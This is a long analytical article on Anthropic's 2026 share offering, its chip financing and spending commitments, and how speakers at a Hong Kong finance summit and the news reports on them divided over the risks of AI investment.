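At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. The payments due in the first year are slightly more than that. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, they average $116 billion a year. To keep them to 60% of its revenue, Anthropic would need about $194 billion a year, nearly three times its current revenue. That is possible for a company that grew by 47% in three months. If it falls short, though, some of its suppliers' contracts will be worth less than they appear to be.

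Some analysts had expected larger commitments. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook had estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue failed to keep up. Its commitments up to 2030 total about $447 billion, well below that level, although it may sign more contracts.

The hyperscalers' results were less encouraging for their shareholders. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all signalled that they would not slow their spending on AI, according to AsiaOne. On 30 October, Morningstar reported that technology shares had fallen after underwhelming results from Intel and Amazon, which added to investors' worries about that spending. Hyperscalers' continued purchases are good evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips, but weaker evidence that the hyperscalers' own customers will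 pay enough to justify the spending, especially if the companies are buying partly to avoid falling behind their rivals.

### Anthropic's share offering

Solomon's claim that strong companies could still raise money got a large test two weeks after the summit. The prices were:

| Date | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Planned range | $70 to $78 |
| 18 November | Offer price | $83 |
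| 19 November | First trade on the Nasdaq exchange | $111.50 |
| 19 November | Close | just over $97 |
| 24 November | Close, after a low of $75.61 | $81.91 |
| 4 December | Close | $91.88 |

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

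CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Other reports put SpaceX's total at $86.2 billion. The larger figure probably includes extra shares, because underwriters often have an option to sell 15% more than planned, and $75 billion plus 15% is $86.25 billion. On the same basis, Anthropic's total could have reached about $93.5 billion.

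Worries about AI drove major American share indices to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. This makes the sale more impressive, because investors evidently doubted AI shares in general and still bought this one, which is close to what Solomon had predicted.

There were also signs that demand for the shares was limited. Before the sale, press reports suggested Anthropic would raise around $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It raised less, at the bottom of the reported valuation range. Within days, the shares fell below the offer price, which Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) called a striking reversal. The closing price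 on 24 November, reported in Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), was 27% below the first trade.

By 4 December the shares had recovered to about 11% above the offer price. Nearly all of that gain came in one day, according to EconoTimes, whose figures imply a close of about $82.79 the day before. Investors can learn very little about the shares' long-run value from a price that can rise 11% in a session. Solomon's case depends on whether the next company can sell shares too. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

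Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The proceeds of its record share sale bring that to roughly $228 billion, about half of what it has promised to pay by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from profits or more investors, so the premise that capital stays available has to hold for years, which one successful sale in November 2026 can't establish.

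### Who keeps the productivity gains

Gray's and Pick's arguments both depended on AI making the economy more productive. Goldman Sachs, one of the firms on stage, had evidence of this. *Goldman Sachs’ David Solomon on whether AI is a bubble* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a Goldman executive who said the firm's software engineers had become about 20% more productive with the older AI coding assistants available in 2025.

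But Goldman was the customer, and a customer's productivity gain may not become revenue for the seller. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and a coding assistant makes her 20% more productive, which is worth $40,000 to her employer. If only one company sells such an assistant, it might charge $30,000. If five companies sell equally good ones, competition may push the price down to $5,000, and the employer keeps the other $35,000. The productivity gain is the same either way, but at $5,000 there may not be enough revenue to pay for the data centres.

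Anthropic's results contain an early sign of this. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This reduced its growth by roughly a tenth and was slightly more than its operating loss. Lower prices probably increased use, so Anthropic would not necessarily have earned the full $600 million by keeping them high. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have been the cause.

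Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made a related argument in October 2025, calling AI "kind of an industrial bubble as opposed to financial bubbles". He meant that society would benefit from the investment even if share prices fell, which is a good reason to welcome the spending but not to buy the shares. His example was the fibre-optic cable laid during the dot-com boom, which stayed useful after some of the companies from that time failed.

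Morgan Stanley's outlook for 2026 was optimistic overall, but warned that debt and credit problems could become major risks if AI investment did not make companies more productive, according to Deep News' *Key 2026 Risk is "AI Capital Boom Fails to Boost Productivity"* (2025). The report put the investment wave at $3 trillion. Pick's range a year later was three to five times larger, though it probably covered a longer period, and the investment still had to make companies more productive.

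This premise has the least evidence of the three. Demand was plainly strong in November 2026, and the best-known companies could raise capital. But whether the owners of the equipment will keep enough of the benefit depends on competition several years from now.

### The November 2025 summit

Solomon and Pick had sounded more worried at the same event a year earlier. On 4 November 2025 Solomon said that share prices were likely to fall 10% to 20% within 12 to 24 months, and Pick expected a fall of 10% to 15%. Both thought such a fall would be healthy. Solomon said it should not change how investors allocate capital in the long run, and Pick said he would welcome a fall not caused by a larger economic shock.

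The S&P 500 fell 1.2% that day, the Nasdaq Composite 2% and Nvidia 4%, according to The Daily Upside's *Wall Street Leaders’ Fears of Froth Finally Bubble into Markets*. The data company Palantir dropped 8% even though it had just beaten analysts' estimates and raised its own forecast, which suggests that investors were more worried about valuations than earnings. It's hard to know how much the two speeches in Hong Kong contributed to the declines. The International Monetary Fund, the head of the Federal Reserve and the governor of the Bank of England had all given similar warnings in the preceding weeks, and investors had mostly ignored them.

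After the forecasts, share prices first rose to new records. By 3 November 2026, the Nasdaq 100 had reportedly fallen far enough to meet the lower end of both forecasts, but the S&P 500 had not. The indices then fell further, reaching seven-month lows on 19 November. Solomon's forecast runs until November 2027.

Neither forecast was especially bold. American shares have historically fallen by 10% or more about once every two years, so a prediction of such a fall within two years will often be right. Still, Solomon went further than Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, who had put the chance of a significant correction at about one in three.

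Solomon's view of AI seems to have changed very little. In October 2025 he told a conference in Turin that a lot of the capital invested in AI would fail to "deliver returns", that he was "not smart enough" to know whether AI was a bubble, and that the boom was just beginning. A year later he was still predicting a long boom in which many investors would lose money, but his emphasis had shifted from the fall in prices to companies' ability to raise money.

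Pick also changed his emphasis, although he still mentioned a correction. In 2025 he had raised a concern about share prices in general, but this time he warned more specifically that other companies could lose access to capital.

Both men also had a reason to sound calmer without changing their minds. If an investor expects technology shares to fall by 10% to 15% and they then fall by 10%, most of the expected loss has already happened.

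## Whether the divide followed each firm's business

Some accounts of the summit describe the banks as optimistic and the asset managers as fearful. The table compares what eleven of the speakers expected with how their firms make money from AI.

| Speaker and firm | Type of business | How the firm earns from AI | View of AI itself | View of prices or credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Solomon, Goldman Sachs | Investment bank | Fees for selling AI companies' shares and bonds | A technology supercycle | Strong companies can still raise money; some investors will lose theirs |
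| Ted Pick, Morgan Stanley | Investment bank | Fees for selling shares and arranging loans | The biggest economic change since the internet | US shares close to a correction; other borrowers may go short |
| Daniel Pinto, JPMorgan | Bank | Fees, and interest on loans | Bullish, but expects slow growth | Prices assume too much growth; a correction is possible |
| Peng Zhao, Citadel Securities | Trading firm | Profits from handling other people's trades | Nobody can know yet | More volatility |
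| Jon Gray, Blackstone | Asset manager | Interest on AI loans, returns on infrastructure, clients' fees | Demand well ahead of supply | More fundraising, at a slower pace |
| Emmanuel Roman, Pimco | Asset manager (bonds) | Interest and price gains on AI bonds, clients' fees | AI financing deals are attractive | Borrowing will outgrow the market |
| John Connaughton, Bain Capital | Private equity firm | Gains on companies it buys and later sells | Unsure that AI companies will earn enough | A bubble that may burst |
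| Jenny Johnson, Franklin Templeton | Asset manager | Yearly fees on clients' investments | Technology platforms now need far more equipment | Investment may have gone too far |
| Jody Jonsson, Capital Group | Asset manager | Yearly fees on clients' investments | Customers are slower than AI companies expect | Profits may fall short |
| Howard Marks, Oaktree | Asset manager (mostly credit) | Interest on loans, clients' fees | Too important to ignore | A crowded trade, but not a true bubble |
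| Bob Prince, Bridgewater | Hedge fund | Trading gains, clients' fees | Demand ahead of supply for now | Companies may build too much |

The people in the table disagreed little about AI itself. None expected the technology to fail, and Prince, though worried, agreed with Gray that computing power was scarce.

On prices and credit, the claim holds for eight of the ten bankers and asset managers. This leaves out Zhao, whose firm is neither a bank nor an asset manager. Six of the seven asset managers were mainly worried, and two of the three bankers were mainly optimistic. But the count classifies each of them as either optimistic or worried. Pick counts as optimistic despite warning of a correction, and Roman as worried although Pimco was still buying.

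The two clear exceptions, Pinto and Gray, weaken the view that the speakers were just promoting their firms' business. Pinto's bank was working on Anthropic's share offering alongside Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*, so he had much the same reason to sound optimistic. Gray's firm, which manages nearly $1.4 trillion, had just agreed to make one of the riskier loans in the AI boom.

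### When each kind of firm gets paid

Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of new shares and pays its banks a 1% fee. The banks earn $100 million on the day of the sale. If the shares fall by 40% over the next year, the investors who bought them lose $4 billion, but the banks keep their $100 million. If the company had postponed the sale because investors were nervous, the banks would have earned nothing.

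An underwriter therefore has a much stronger interest in the deal happening than in what the shares are worth later. It also needs to win the next deal, and a bank whose chief executive calls AI shares overpriced may have trouble persuading an AI company to hire it.

金融界 reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley both had leading underwriting roles in Anthropic's offering and important roles in SpaceX's listing in June. SpaceX raised $86.2 billion, about half of the $160.6 billion that all US listings had raised by 19 August, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. At the illustrative fee of 1%, the underwriters would have shared about $860 million from SpaceX's listing and about $810 million from Anthropic's. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which gives every large investment bank a reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

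Reputation limits how far a bank can push this. The bank sells one offering after another to many of the same investors, who will pay less next time if the last few went badly. Still, investors lose money on a bad deal straight away, while the bank loses some future business.

Lenders and shareholders bear the later losses, but a lender gains nothing extra if the company thrives. That alone would make Roman more cautious than a shareholder with the same forecast for AI.

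That doesn't explain why Johnson and Jonsson were worried. An asset manager that charges 0.5% a year on $1 trillion of assets earns $5 billion, but only $4.5 billion if falling markets cut those assets by 10%. A crash in AI shares would cost both firms money, and so would a warning that scared clients out of the market. That makes their warnings somewhat more credible, although a manager who owns fewer AI shares than competitors also has a reason to tell clients that those shares are risky.

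### The $63 billion loan for Anthropic's chips

The $63 billion financing shows that banks can carry losses too. According to Broadcom's press release, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new company set up only for this deal borrows the money, buys the chips and networking equipment, and repays the lenders from Anthropic's rent. Deliveries start in 2027.

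The press release doesn't break down the loans, but two people familiar with the deal put the first-lien part at about $43.5 billion, or 69%, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Blackstone's share is $9 billion, as 董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！博通CEO"亲自下场"，华尔街紧盯明年Q1"巨债发行*, reports from The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. That gives roughly this structure:

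| Part of the loan | Size | Who provides it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lien | $43.5 billion | Arranged by Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley | First claim on the chips, plus Broadcom's guarantee |
| Second lien, committed | $9 billion | Blackstone | Claim on what is left, no guarantee |
| Second lien, remainder | about $10.5 billion | Other lenders | Claim on what is left, no guarantee |

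Broadcom calls Blackstone the sole provider of the "committed portion" of the second lien, which suggests that the remaining $10.5 billion had no committed lender when the companies announced the deal.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding lease payments and what the equipment sells for. Suppose Anthropic still owes $40 billion when it defaults, 72.5% of which is $29 billion. If the used chips sell for only $15 billion, Broadcom pays the other $14 billion, which goes to the first-lien lenders. Blackstone and the other second-lien lenders get almost nothing.

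Second-lien lenders expect to be paid for taking this risk. In June, Apollo and Blackstone arranged a similar $35 billion deal for Anthropic. The notes backed by Broadcom yielded 5.75%, while the junior debt without that backing paid 8.5%, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. If junior lenders would lose everything in a default, the extra 2.75 percentage points offset a default risk of about 2.5% a year. If the risk were 5% a year, the safer notes would return more on average.

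So Gray was speaking as a lender with a lot to lose. His optimism in Hong Kong could be seen as protecting a loan his firm had already promised to make. But the loan also makes it more likely he meant what he said, because Blackstone could have put the $9 billion into something safer.

The banks were less confident than their public statements suggested. 董 reports that some of them considered pulling out in the weeks before the announcement, because interest rates had risen and they thought the return was too low for the risk. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the final weekend talking to bank executives and agreed to a higher interest rate and stronger protection against losses. Tan said in the press release that the deal showed that "there is capital available to finance such growth", but he had needed to offer the banks better terms to get it.

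Broadcom is also taking on a lot of risk for a chip supplier. Its guarantee in the June deal was worth up to $29 billion, so the two guarantees together could reach about $72 billion before counting repayments and the resale value of the chips. Moody's, the credit rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if the company did several such deals in a short time.

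### What the banks said and held in October

Two weeks before the chip deal, the largest American banks discussed AI with analysts when they reported quarterly results. BNN Bloomberg's *As Wall Street banks finance and adopt AI, risks mount* (2026) collected the main remarks.

Solomon said he was proud of Goldman's role in AI investment, but that it was important to be careful about what the bank financed because "no one knows how the demands for capital and compute will evolve". Jane Fraser, Citigroup's chief executive, was more confident. She did not believe higher interest rates would slow investment in AI infrastructure, because there was "simply not enough compute". Brian Moynihan of Bank of America stressed how much AI spending mattered to the bank's investment-grade debt business and its lending to riskier companies.

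Solomon said nearly the same thing to analysts in October and to potential clients in November. He mentioned the uncertainty both times, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had only been trying to sell.

A bank that arranges a loan often has to hold it for a while before it can sell it to investors. In the chip deal, the banks plan to turn about half of their loans into roughly $21 billion of bonds and sell them in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest. They have already promised a cap on the interest rate. Suppose the bonds pay 6% and the borrower repays them in five equal yearly instalments. If investors want 7% by the time of the sale, they will pay only about $97.40 for each $100 of bonds. The banks would lose about $540 million on the $21 billion, which could easily be more than their fees, and they would still own the other half of the loans.

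This was already happening on a smaller scale. According to 董, many banks were still working through AI loans they had promised earlier in the year. Some had sold loans at a discount to free up capital, while others had kept them and had less room for new ones. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre operated by Lambda, which rents out computing power, even after roughly doubling the yield it offered.

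That is a tiny sum for Morgan Stanley. But when Pick warned in Hong Kong that AI might take money away from other companies, his bank already had some experience of lenders becoming less willing to lend.

So banks can collect their fees and walk away from share listings much more easily than from these loans. If Robert Rubin is right that large, well-capitalised banks provide most of the lending to AI companies, those banks have good reason to share Roman's worries.

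### Pimco's trades

Pimco's behaviour in 2026 fits Roman's warning quite well. The firm bought heavily into two of the best-known AI data centre deals and then sold about half of each position, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*.

The first deal was for Meta's data centre in Louisiana. 杨 puts it at about $18 billion, which is probably Pimco's share of the $27 billion the project borrowed. Pimco sold about $3 billion of these bonds within six to eight months, when they were trading above face value. The second deal was for an Oracle data centre campus in Michigan, where Pimco invested about $10 billion. Pimco was the anchor investor in both deals, meaning that its large early commitment made them possible, and it paid well below the official issue price.

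The Oracle bonds have since dropped from 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88. If Pimco sold $5 billion of them near the issue price, it avoided a loss of about $540 million. It has a similar paper loss on the $5 billion it kept, less any discount it got when it bought them. Selling half was a good trade, but Pimco was still one of the largest holders in both deals and would lose money if AI borrowers got into trouble.

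It later also turned down the Broadcom financing for Anthropic, about $11 billion of high-risk bonds from the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and a loan for an Oracle-related data centre in New Mexico. But it took $4 billion of a large SpaceX financing that will help pay for AI. According to 金融界, it had hedged some of its investments with contracts that pay out when interest rates rise.

Another part of Pimco was buying AI shares. Emmanuel Sharef, who runs its $19 billion Balanced Income and Growth Fund, held relatively few hyperscaler shares because the companies' spending was straining their balance sheets. The fund preferred Asian companies that make chips and other parts for data centres, China Money Network reported in September. Those suppliers depend on the same spending, but Sharef considered their shares more reasonably priced.

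### Whether Pimco gains from a warning

A cynic might say that Roman wanted to frighten other lenders so that Pimco could charge more. If fewer investors want AI bonds, borrowers have to offer higher yields, and whoever still buys the bonds earns more.

But higher yields also reduce the value of the bonds a lender already owns. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of ten-year bonds that pay 6%, and plans to buy another $4 billion. Yields then rise to 7%. The old bonds lose about 7% of their value, or $700 million. The new ones pay an extra $40 million a year for ten years, which is worth about $280 million today. The fund is $420 million worse off. To gain from its own warning, it would have to buy more new bonds than the $10 billion it already owns.

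Pimco moved closer to the point where it would benefit from a warning about AI debt when it sold half its bonds. The hedges help less than they seem to, because they pay out when interest rates rise in general, while such a warning would mainly raise AI borrowers' yields relative to everyone else's.

The Oracle deal is the best evidence for the cynical view that each firm's position followed its business. Dan Ivascyn, Pimco's chief investment officer, had warned publicly about the trillions of dollars flowing into AI infrastructure. In late 2025 he offered to anchor the $16 billion financing, but only on terms that included a better yield. According to an automated brief from 金融界, Bank of America first asked investors about shorter and cheaper bonds, then returned months later and accepted Pimco's terms.

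However, Bank of America had a reason to give in that had little to do with Pimco's speeches. It had already lent billions to related Oracle projects, and some lenders were having trouble reselling that debt. Pimco could ask for more because willing lenders were scarce, which is the problem Roman described in Hong Kong. In September, other bond buyers were also cautious about AI companies' bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*.

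If Roman's summit speech was meant to raise yields, it did not obviously succeed. In late September, highly rated bonds backed by data centres that hyperscalers rent yielded nearly 1.8 percentage points more than the same hyperscalers' ordinary bonds. By 10 November, a week after the speech, the gap had narrowed to about 1.46 points.

Pimco then published a note arguing the opposite. Its strategist Lotfi Karoui expected the gap to narrow further because permit restrictions and rising costs were delaying data centres, which reduced the supply of new bonds, 金融界 reported on 17 November. He thought companies would spread their spending over a longer period rather than cut it drastically. In September he had also played down the idea that AI borrowing was pushing up US government bond yields, and a firm trying to scare off other lenders would be unlikely to publish either note.

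Pimco still owned billions of dollars of AI bonds, whose prices rise when the yield spread narrows, so good news helped it too. If Pimco had reasons both to warn and to reassure, we can't use its motives to decide which message to doubt.

### What incentives can and cannot show

I would use a speaker's incentives to decide which claims to check first, and then check them.

Gray had an obvious business reason to claim that demand for computing power exceeds supply, since Blackstone makes loans based on that view. The claim holds up fairly well. Anthropic, for example, was paying a large premium for short-term computing capacity. Solomon's claim that strong companies could still raise money also holds up, with the qualification that the chip deal nearly lost some of its banks before Broadcom offered better terms. Roman's comparison of $10 trillion with the $12 trillion bond market needs a bigger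 correction, whether or not Pimco benefits from it.

Solomon and Pick both sounded more worried in November 2025, before their banks had worked on the SpaceX and Anthropic listings, than they did at the 2026 summit. Fees from the listings could explain the change, but the fall in technology shares before the summit could explain it equally well. Two speeches each from two people are not enough to separate the explanations.

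A firm's business also doesn't determine what everyone who works there thinks. Ten days after Moynihan told analysts how important AI spending was to Bank of America, 证券时报 reported that the bank's chief economist, Claudio Irigoyen, expected companies to invest too much. Both can be right, since overinvestment earns a bank plenty of fees while it lasts.

Finally, the eleven people in the table are not a representative sample of the industry. They make up about 4% of those who attended the main summit. The organisers chose who would speak, and reporters chose which remarks to quote. Reporters would have been less likely to quote someone who said that AI shares were probably priced about right.

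Even without that problem, ten people are too few to show that the divide followed each firm's business. Two of the three bankers and one of the seven asset managers were optimists. If their views had nothing to do with their jobs, at least two of the three optimists would still be bankers about 18% of the time. If we also count Pinto, the third banker, who was bullish on AI itself but not on the prices, then all three bankers and only one asset manager are optimists. Chance would produce that split only about 3% of the time. The apparent strength of the divide therefore depends heavily on how we classify Pinto.

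## How news reports described the divide

On 3 November Bloomberg reported that Wall Street chief executives and big global money managers were at odds over the risks of AI. Accounts of two opposing camps then appeared in Chinese and Ukrainian, apparently based on that report. Other journalists wrote quite different stories about the same summit. Someone who read only one account could easily misunderstand who was worried, and about what.

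### Six reports from one day

The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, does not divide the speakers into banks and asset managers. 金融界, a Chinese financial website that credits the news service Jin10, sorts them into two camps under separate subheadings. The Chinese business news organisation Caixin and the South Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스 each had a reporter at the summit. *美股是否会迎来更大范围调整，华尔街大佬最新发声* (2026), from 中新经纬, the financial arm of China News Service, covers only the session that David Solomon and Ted Pick shared. Internetua's *Волатильність проти перспектив* (2026) is a short Ukrainian rewrite.

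| Outlet | Hong Kong time, 3 November | Main point of the headline | First speaker quoted or named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 金融界 | 14:11 | Wall Street giants argue fiercely about an AI bubble | Emmanuel Roman |
| Caixin | 14:37 | AI financing may be heading for excess | Emmanuel Roman |
| 파이낸셜뉴스 | 15:15 | Finance chiefs count on earnings and AI demand, and look to Asia | Scott Nuttall of KKR |
| Reuters, on AsiaOne | 16:08 | Big technology deals must keep pace with the boom, but risks are high | Jon Gray |
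| 中新经纬 | 16:44 | Will US shares face a wider correction? | Ted Pick |
| Internetua | 21:55 | Wall Street and funds are split over AI | Nobody |

Coverage varied partly because the outlets serve different readers. A South Korean newspaper's readers, for example, have reason to care what KKR thinks about investing in their country. Caixin had been following the risks of AI finance for weeks, and that afternoon it published three cautious headlines within two hours, about Roman's warning, Anthropic's operating loss, and the Chinese regulator Xiao Yuanqi's concern about crowding out.

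The choice of speakers mattered more than the headlines. Reuters and 金融界 had only four speakers in common:

| Speaker | Reuters | 金融界 |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Gray, Blackstone | Demand is ahead of supply | Underestimating AI is also a risk |
| David Solomon, Goldman Sachs | Strong companies can raise money; some investors will lose theirs | A technology supercycle, with volatility |
| Ted Pick, Morgan Stanley | US shares are close to a correction | Up to $15 trillion of spending, which may squeeze out other companies |
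| Emmanuel Roman, Pimco | AI deals are attractive | AI financing will become excessive |
| Daniel Pinto, JPMorgan | AI shares could see a correction | Absent |
| Peng Zhao, Citadel Securities | Nobody can know AI's revenue potential | Absent |
| John Connaughton, Jenny Johnson, Jody Jonsson, Howard Marks | Absent | All worried |

The Reuters report almost reverses the two-camp account. The only two asset managers in it, Gray and Roman, sound keen on AI deals, while the clearest warning about prices comes from Pinto, a banker.

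金融界 has five worried asset managers and three optimists, with no exceptions. The split is this clean because the article leaves out Pinto and puts Gray under a subheading about investment banks, although Blackstone is an asset manager. If the speakers' views were unrelated to their jobs, a perfect split like this would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The figure was about 18% for the weaker split among the ten bankers and asset managers counted earlier. Much of the pattern's apparent strength therefore comes from how the article chose and sorted its speakers.

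### Roman as a buyer and as a pessimist

Reuters cites Roman only in the last sentence of its report, where he calls AI financing deals attractive and expects more of them for Pimco. In Caixin, he warns that AI financing will at some point be "too much" and that something is then "going to break".

Both reports are accurate. Pimco had anchored two of the best-known data centre financings and was still taking part in selected deals, and Roman thought the total was becoming dangerous. But a Reuters reader might conclude that one of the world's largest bond investors had confidence in the whole boom, while a Caixin reader might assume that Pimco was getting out. Neither would see that the two remarks are connected, because heavy borrowing lets a selective lender insist on better terms.

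Chinese-language outlets reported the warning first. 新浪财经 published a two-sentence flash at 10:10 a.m., and 钛媒体 followed at 12:14 p.m. with the figure of $2 trillion a year and the comparison with the US bond market. Neither flash mentions that Pimco was lending to AI companies. The Reuters report appeared on AsiaOne about six hours after the first flash and omits the $10 trillion figure.

The Chinese reports also differ on whether Roman meant debt or financing in general. Caixin is the safest of them to quote because it prints his key words in English.

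金融界 gives the fullest account of Pimco, although it divides the debate rigidly into camps. It reports Roman's warning, then describes Pimco's AI lending, bond sales and hedges, so a reader could infer that Pimco was a lender becoming more selective. But it omits Roman's remark that the deals were attractive.

### Solomon and Pick at greater length

中新经纬 reported more of what the two bank chiefs said, including several worries. Pick thought the biggest danger to share prices was a jump in energy prices caused by war. Roman had also named a wider war in the Middle East as a possible trigger for trouble, so the supposed optimist and pessimist agreed on this point. Pick also mentioned local opposition to new data centres, and expected some AI projects to fail because their financing was badly designed.

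Solomon, whom 金融界 lists among the optimists, agreed with Pick that the risks needed attention and added one of his own. Ten companies accounted for 65% of the growth in the S&P 500's profits, he said, and if their profits disappointed, the other 490 could do little to make up for it.

The reports of Pick's remarks about a correction are harder to reconcile. According to Reuters, he saw early signs that US markets were nearing one, with most shares in the major indices down by nearly 10%. According to 中新经纬, he argued that a hidden correction had already happened to some extent, because 85% of S&P 500 shares had fallen 10% from their highs and more than 60% of those in the much broader Russell 3000 had fallen 20%.

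Both versions can be true, since a few giant companies can hold up an index while most of its members fall. Investors may be wise to wait before buying if a correction is coming, but if most shares have already had one, some of them may be cheap. Pick seems to have been undecided. He thought the market might need a "clearing event", presumably a shock that drives out nervous sellers, before the usual year-end rise could begin.

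EconoTimes may have named the wrong index when it reported that about 60% of the S&P 500's members were in bear markets. Pick gave almost the same percentage for the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller companies.

中新经纬 reports that Pick's estimate of $10 trillion to $15 trillion covers the next ten years, or $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. Roman's $10 trillion covers five years, or $2 trillion a year. Pick, the banker who defended the boom, was therefore expecting slower spending than Roman, the bond investor who warned about it. 金融界 and Internetua both print Pick's range without the ten-year period, which makes it look as if he expected more spending than Roman did.

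Pick also estimated that the spending would add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to real growth in the United States. After ten years, the economy would be about 5% to 7% larger than it would otherwise have been. For an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion a year. AI companies would collect only part of it, but the estimate is at least a direct response to doubts that the spending will pay off. Neither Reuters nor 金融界 included the estimate.

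Solomon also had an answer to Roman, though no report compared their figures. Roman compared AI's needs, which he put at $2 trillion a year, with a US bond market of $12 trillion. Solomon pointed to $160 trillion of listed shares worldwide, an even larger market for government bonds and other fixed-income investments, and tens of trillions of dollars in cash and similar holdings. Roman's $2 trillion is 17% of the US bond market figure but 1.25% of the value of the listed shares.

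Solomon's comparison understates the problem, and Roman's overstates it. The $160 trillion is the price of shares that people already own, and they can't spend it on new AI shares without selling something to someone else. The cash is a better measure of what is available, although its owners may be holding it because they don't want to take risks. The two men disagreed about how much money AI companies can draw on, but readers learned much less about that than about who was optimistic.

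### From Bloomberg to the rewrites

Internetua credits the Ukrainian business site mind.ua and links to Bloomberg's report, so its text is at least two steps from the original. 金融界 credits only Jin10. But the Chinese and Ukrainian articles probably have the same origin, because both mention crowded trades, the technology companies' shift to a business that needs heavy investment, the Nasdaq 100's correction, the $10 trillion to $15 trillion range, and the idea that AI is the greatest economic change in decades.

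The 金融界 and Internetua rewrites also narrow one side of the argument. The web address of Bloomberg's article refers to Wall Street chief executives, a term loose enough to include the head of a firm like Blackstone. 金融界 and Internetua refer instead to Wall Street banks, and Blackstone is not a bank. That may be how Gray ended up in the wrong group.

The Ukrainian version omits more detail. It names no speakers, so it presents Pick's personal estimate as the view of investment bank chiefs in general. It also leaves out his warning about crowding out. It changes Solomon's claim that strong companies can raise money into a claim that capital markets are fully open to the largest technology companies. 中新经纬 reports that he attached another condition, that investors will provide the money at reasonable valuations.

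Internetua's rewrite presents a bubble as less certain than 金融界 does, but a decline as more certain. In 金融界, Connaughton believes a bubble already exists and may eventually burst. In Internetua, investors warn that a bubble may be forming and that a further fall is inevitable.

Internetua ends by noting that both sides accept the fundamental importance of AI, a qualification that the sharper Chinese version lacks. Nearly everyone quoted from the summit shared that view.

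Other outlets reprinted Reuters' report. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arab newspaper with an English edition, ran it under the same headline about two hours after AsiaOne. The main visible change was the picture. AsiaOne used a stock photograph of a miniature robot and a toy hand, while Asharq Al-Awsat used one of Solomon speaking at the summit. Both versions kept the report's qualifications but also its gaps, so readers of both outlets saw Roman described only as a buyer.

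Bloomberg had not divided the speakers this way a year earlier. Its report on the 2025 summit, *Global Financiers Fret Over US Insurers, Immigration Curbs*, opens with concerns from both bankers and investors. Colm Kelleher, the chairman of the bank UBS, warned about American insurers, while Ron O'Hanley of State Street, which manages and safeguards investments, criticised US immigration policy. The different treatment in 2026 may reflect a change in what the speakers said, since Solomon and Pick had stressed falling share prices more in 2025.

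### The official message from Hong Kong

The hosts wanted to talk about resilience and Hong Kong. According to Now財經台's report on the opening speeches, Eddie Yue of the HKMA said the global financial system had held up well despite changes in trade policy, more wars and rapid technological change. He hoped that rethinking the rules would help those present avoid harm, or at least reduce it.

John Lee, Hong Kong's chief executive, said that investors always look for certainty, clarity and confidence, and that the city could provide them. He cited its first five-year plan, the free movement of money and talent, and its links with the mainland and the rest of the world. He also mentioned a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen later that month. Judging by Caixin's headline on his remarks, Vice Premier He Lifeng had a similar message, promising support for Hong Kong's openness and further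 policies to help the city.

None of this addressed whether AI shares were too expensive, and the opening speeches gave little sign of a dispute. This is unsurprising, since Hong Kong's economy relies heavily on finance and the summit is partly meant to promote the city. Foreign newspapers also used some of the official material. 파이낸셜뉴스 illustrated its article with Hong Kong government photographs of Solomon and Pick on stage with an HKMA official, and EconoTimes opened its report with the HKMA's attendance figures.

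Paul Chan, the financial secretary, told reporters that participants were concerned about returns on AI investment. Xiao, a mainland regulator, was more critical of the boom than either American bank chief.

Coverage of the summit is easy to confuse with coverage of another event in Hong Kong that week. In *AI Bubble*, an article for The Astana Times in Kazakhstan, Kemelova (2026) reports on investors looking for AI's real value to businesses. The full headline shows that they met at a forum at Cyberport, a technology park in the city, so their remarks were not part of the dispute at the HKMA's summit.
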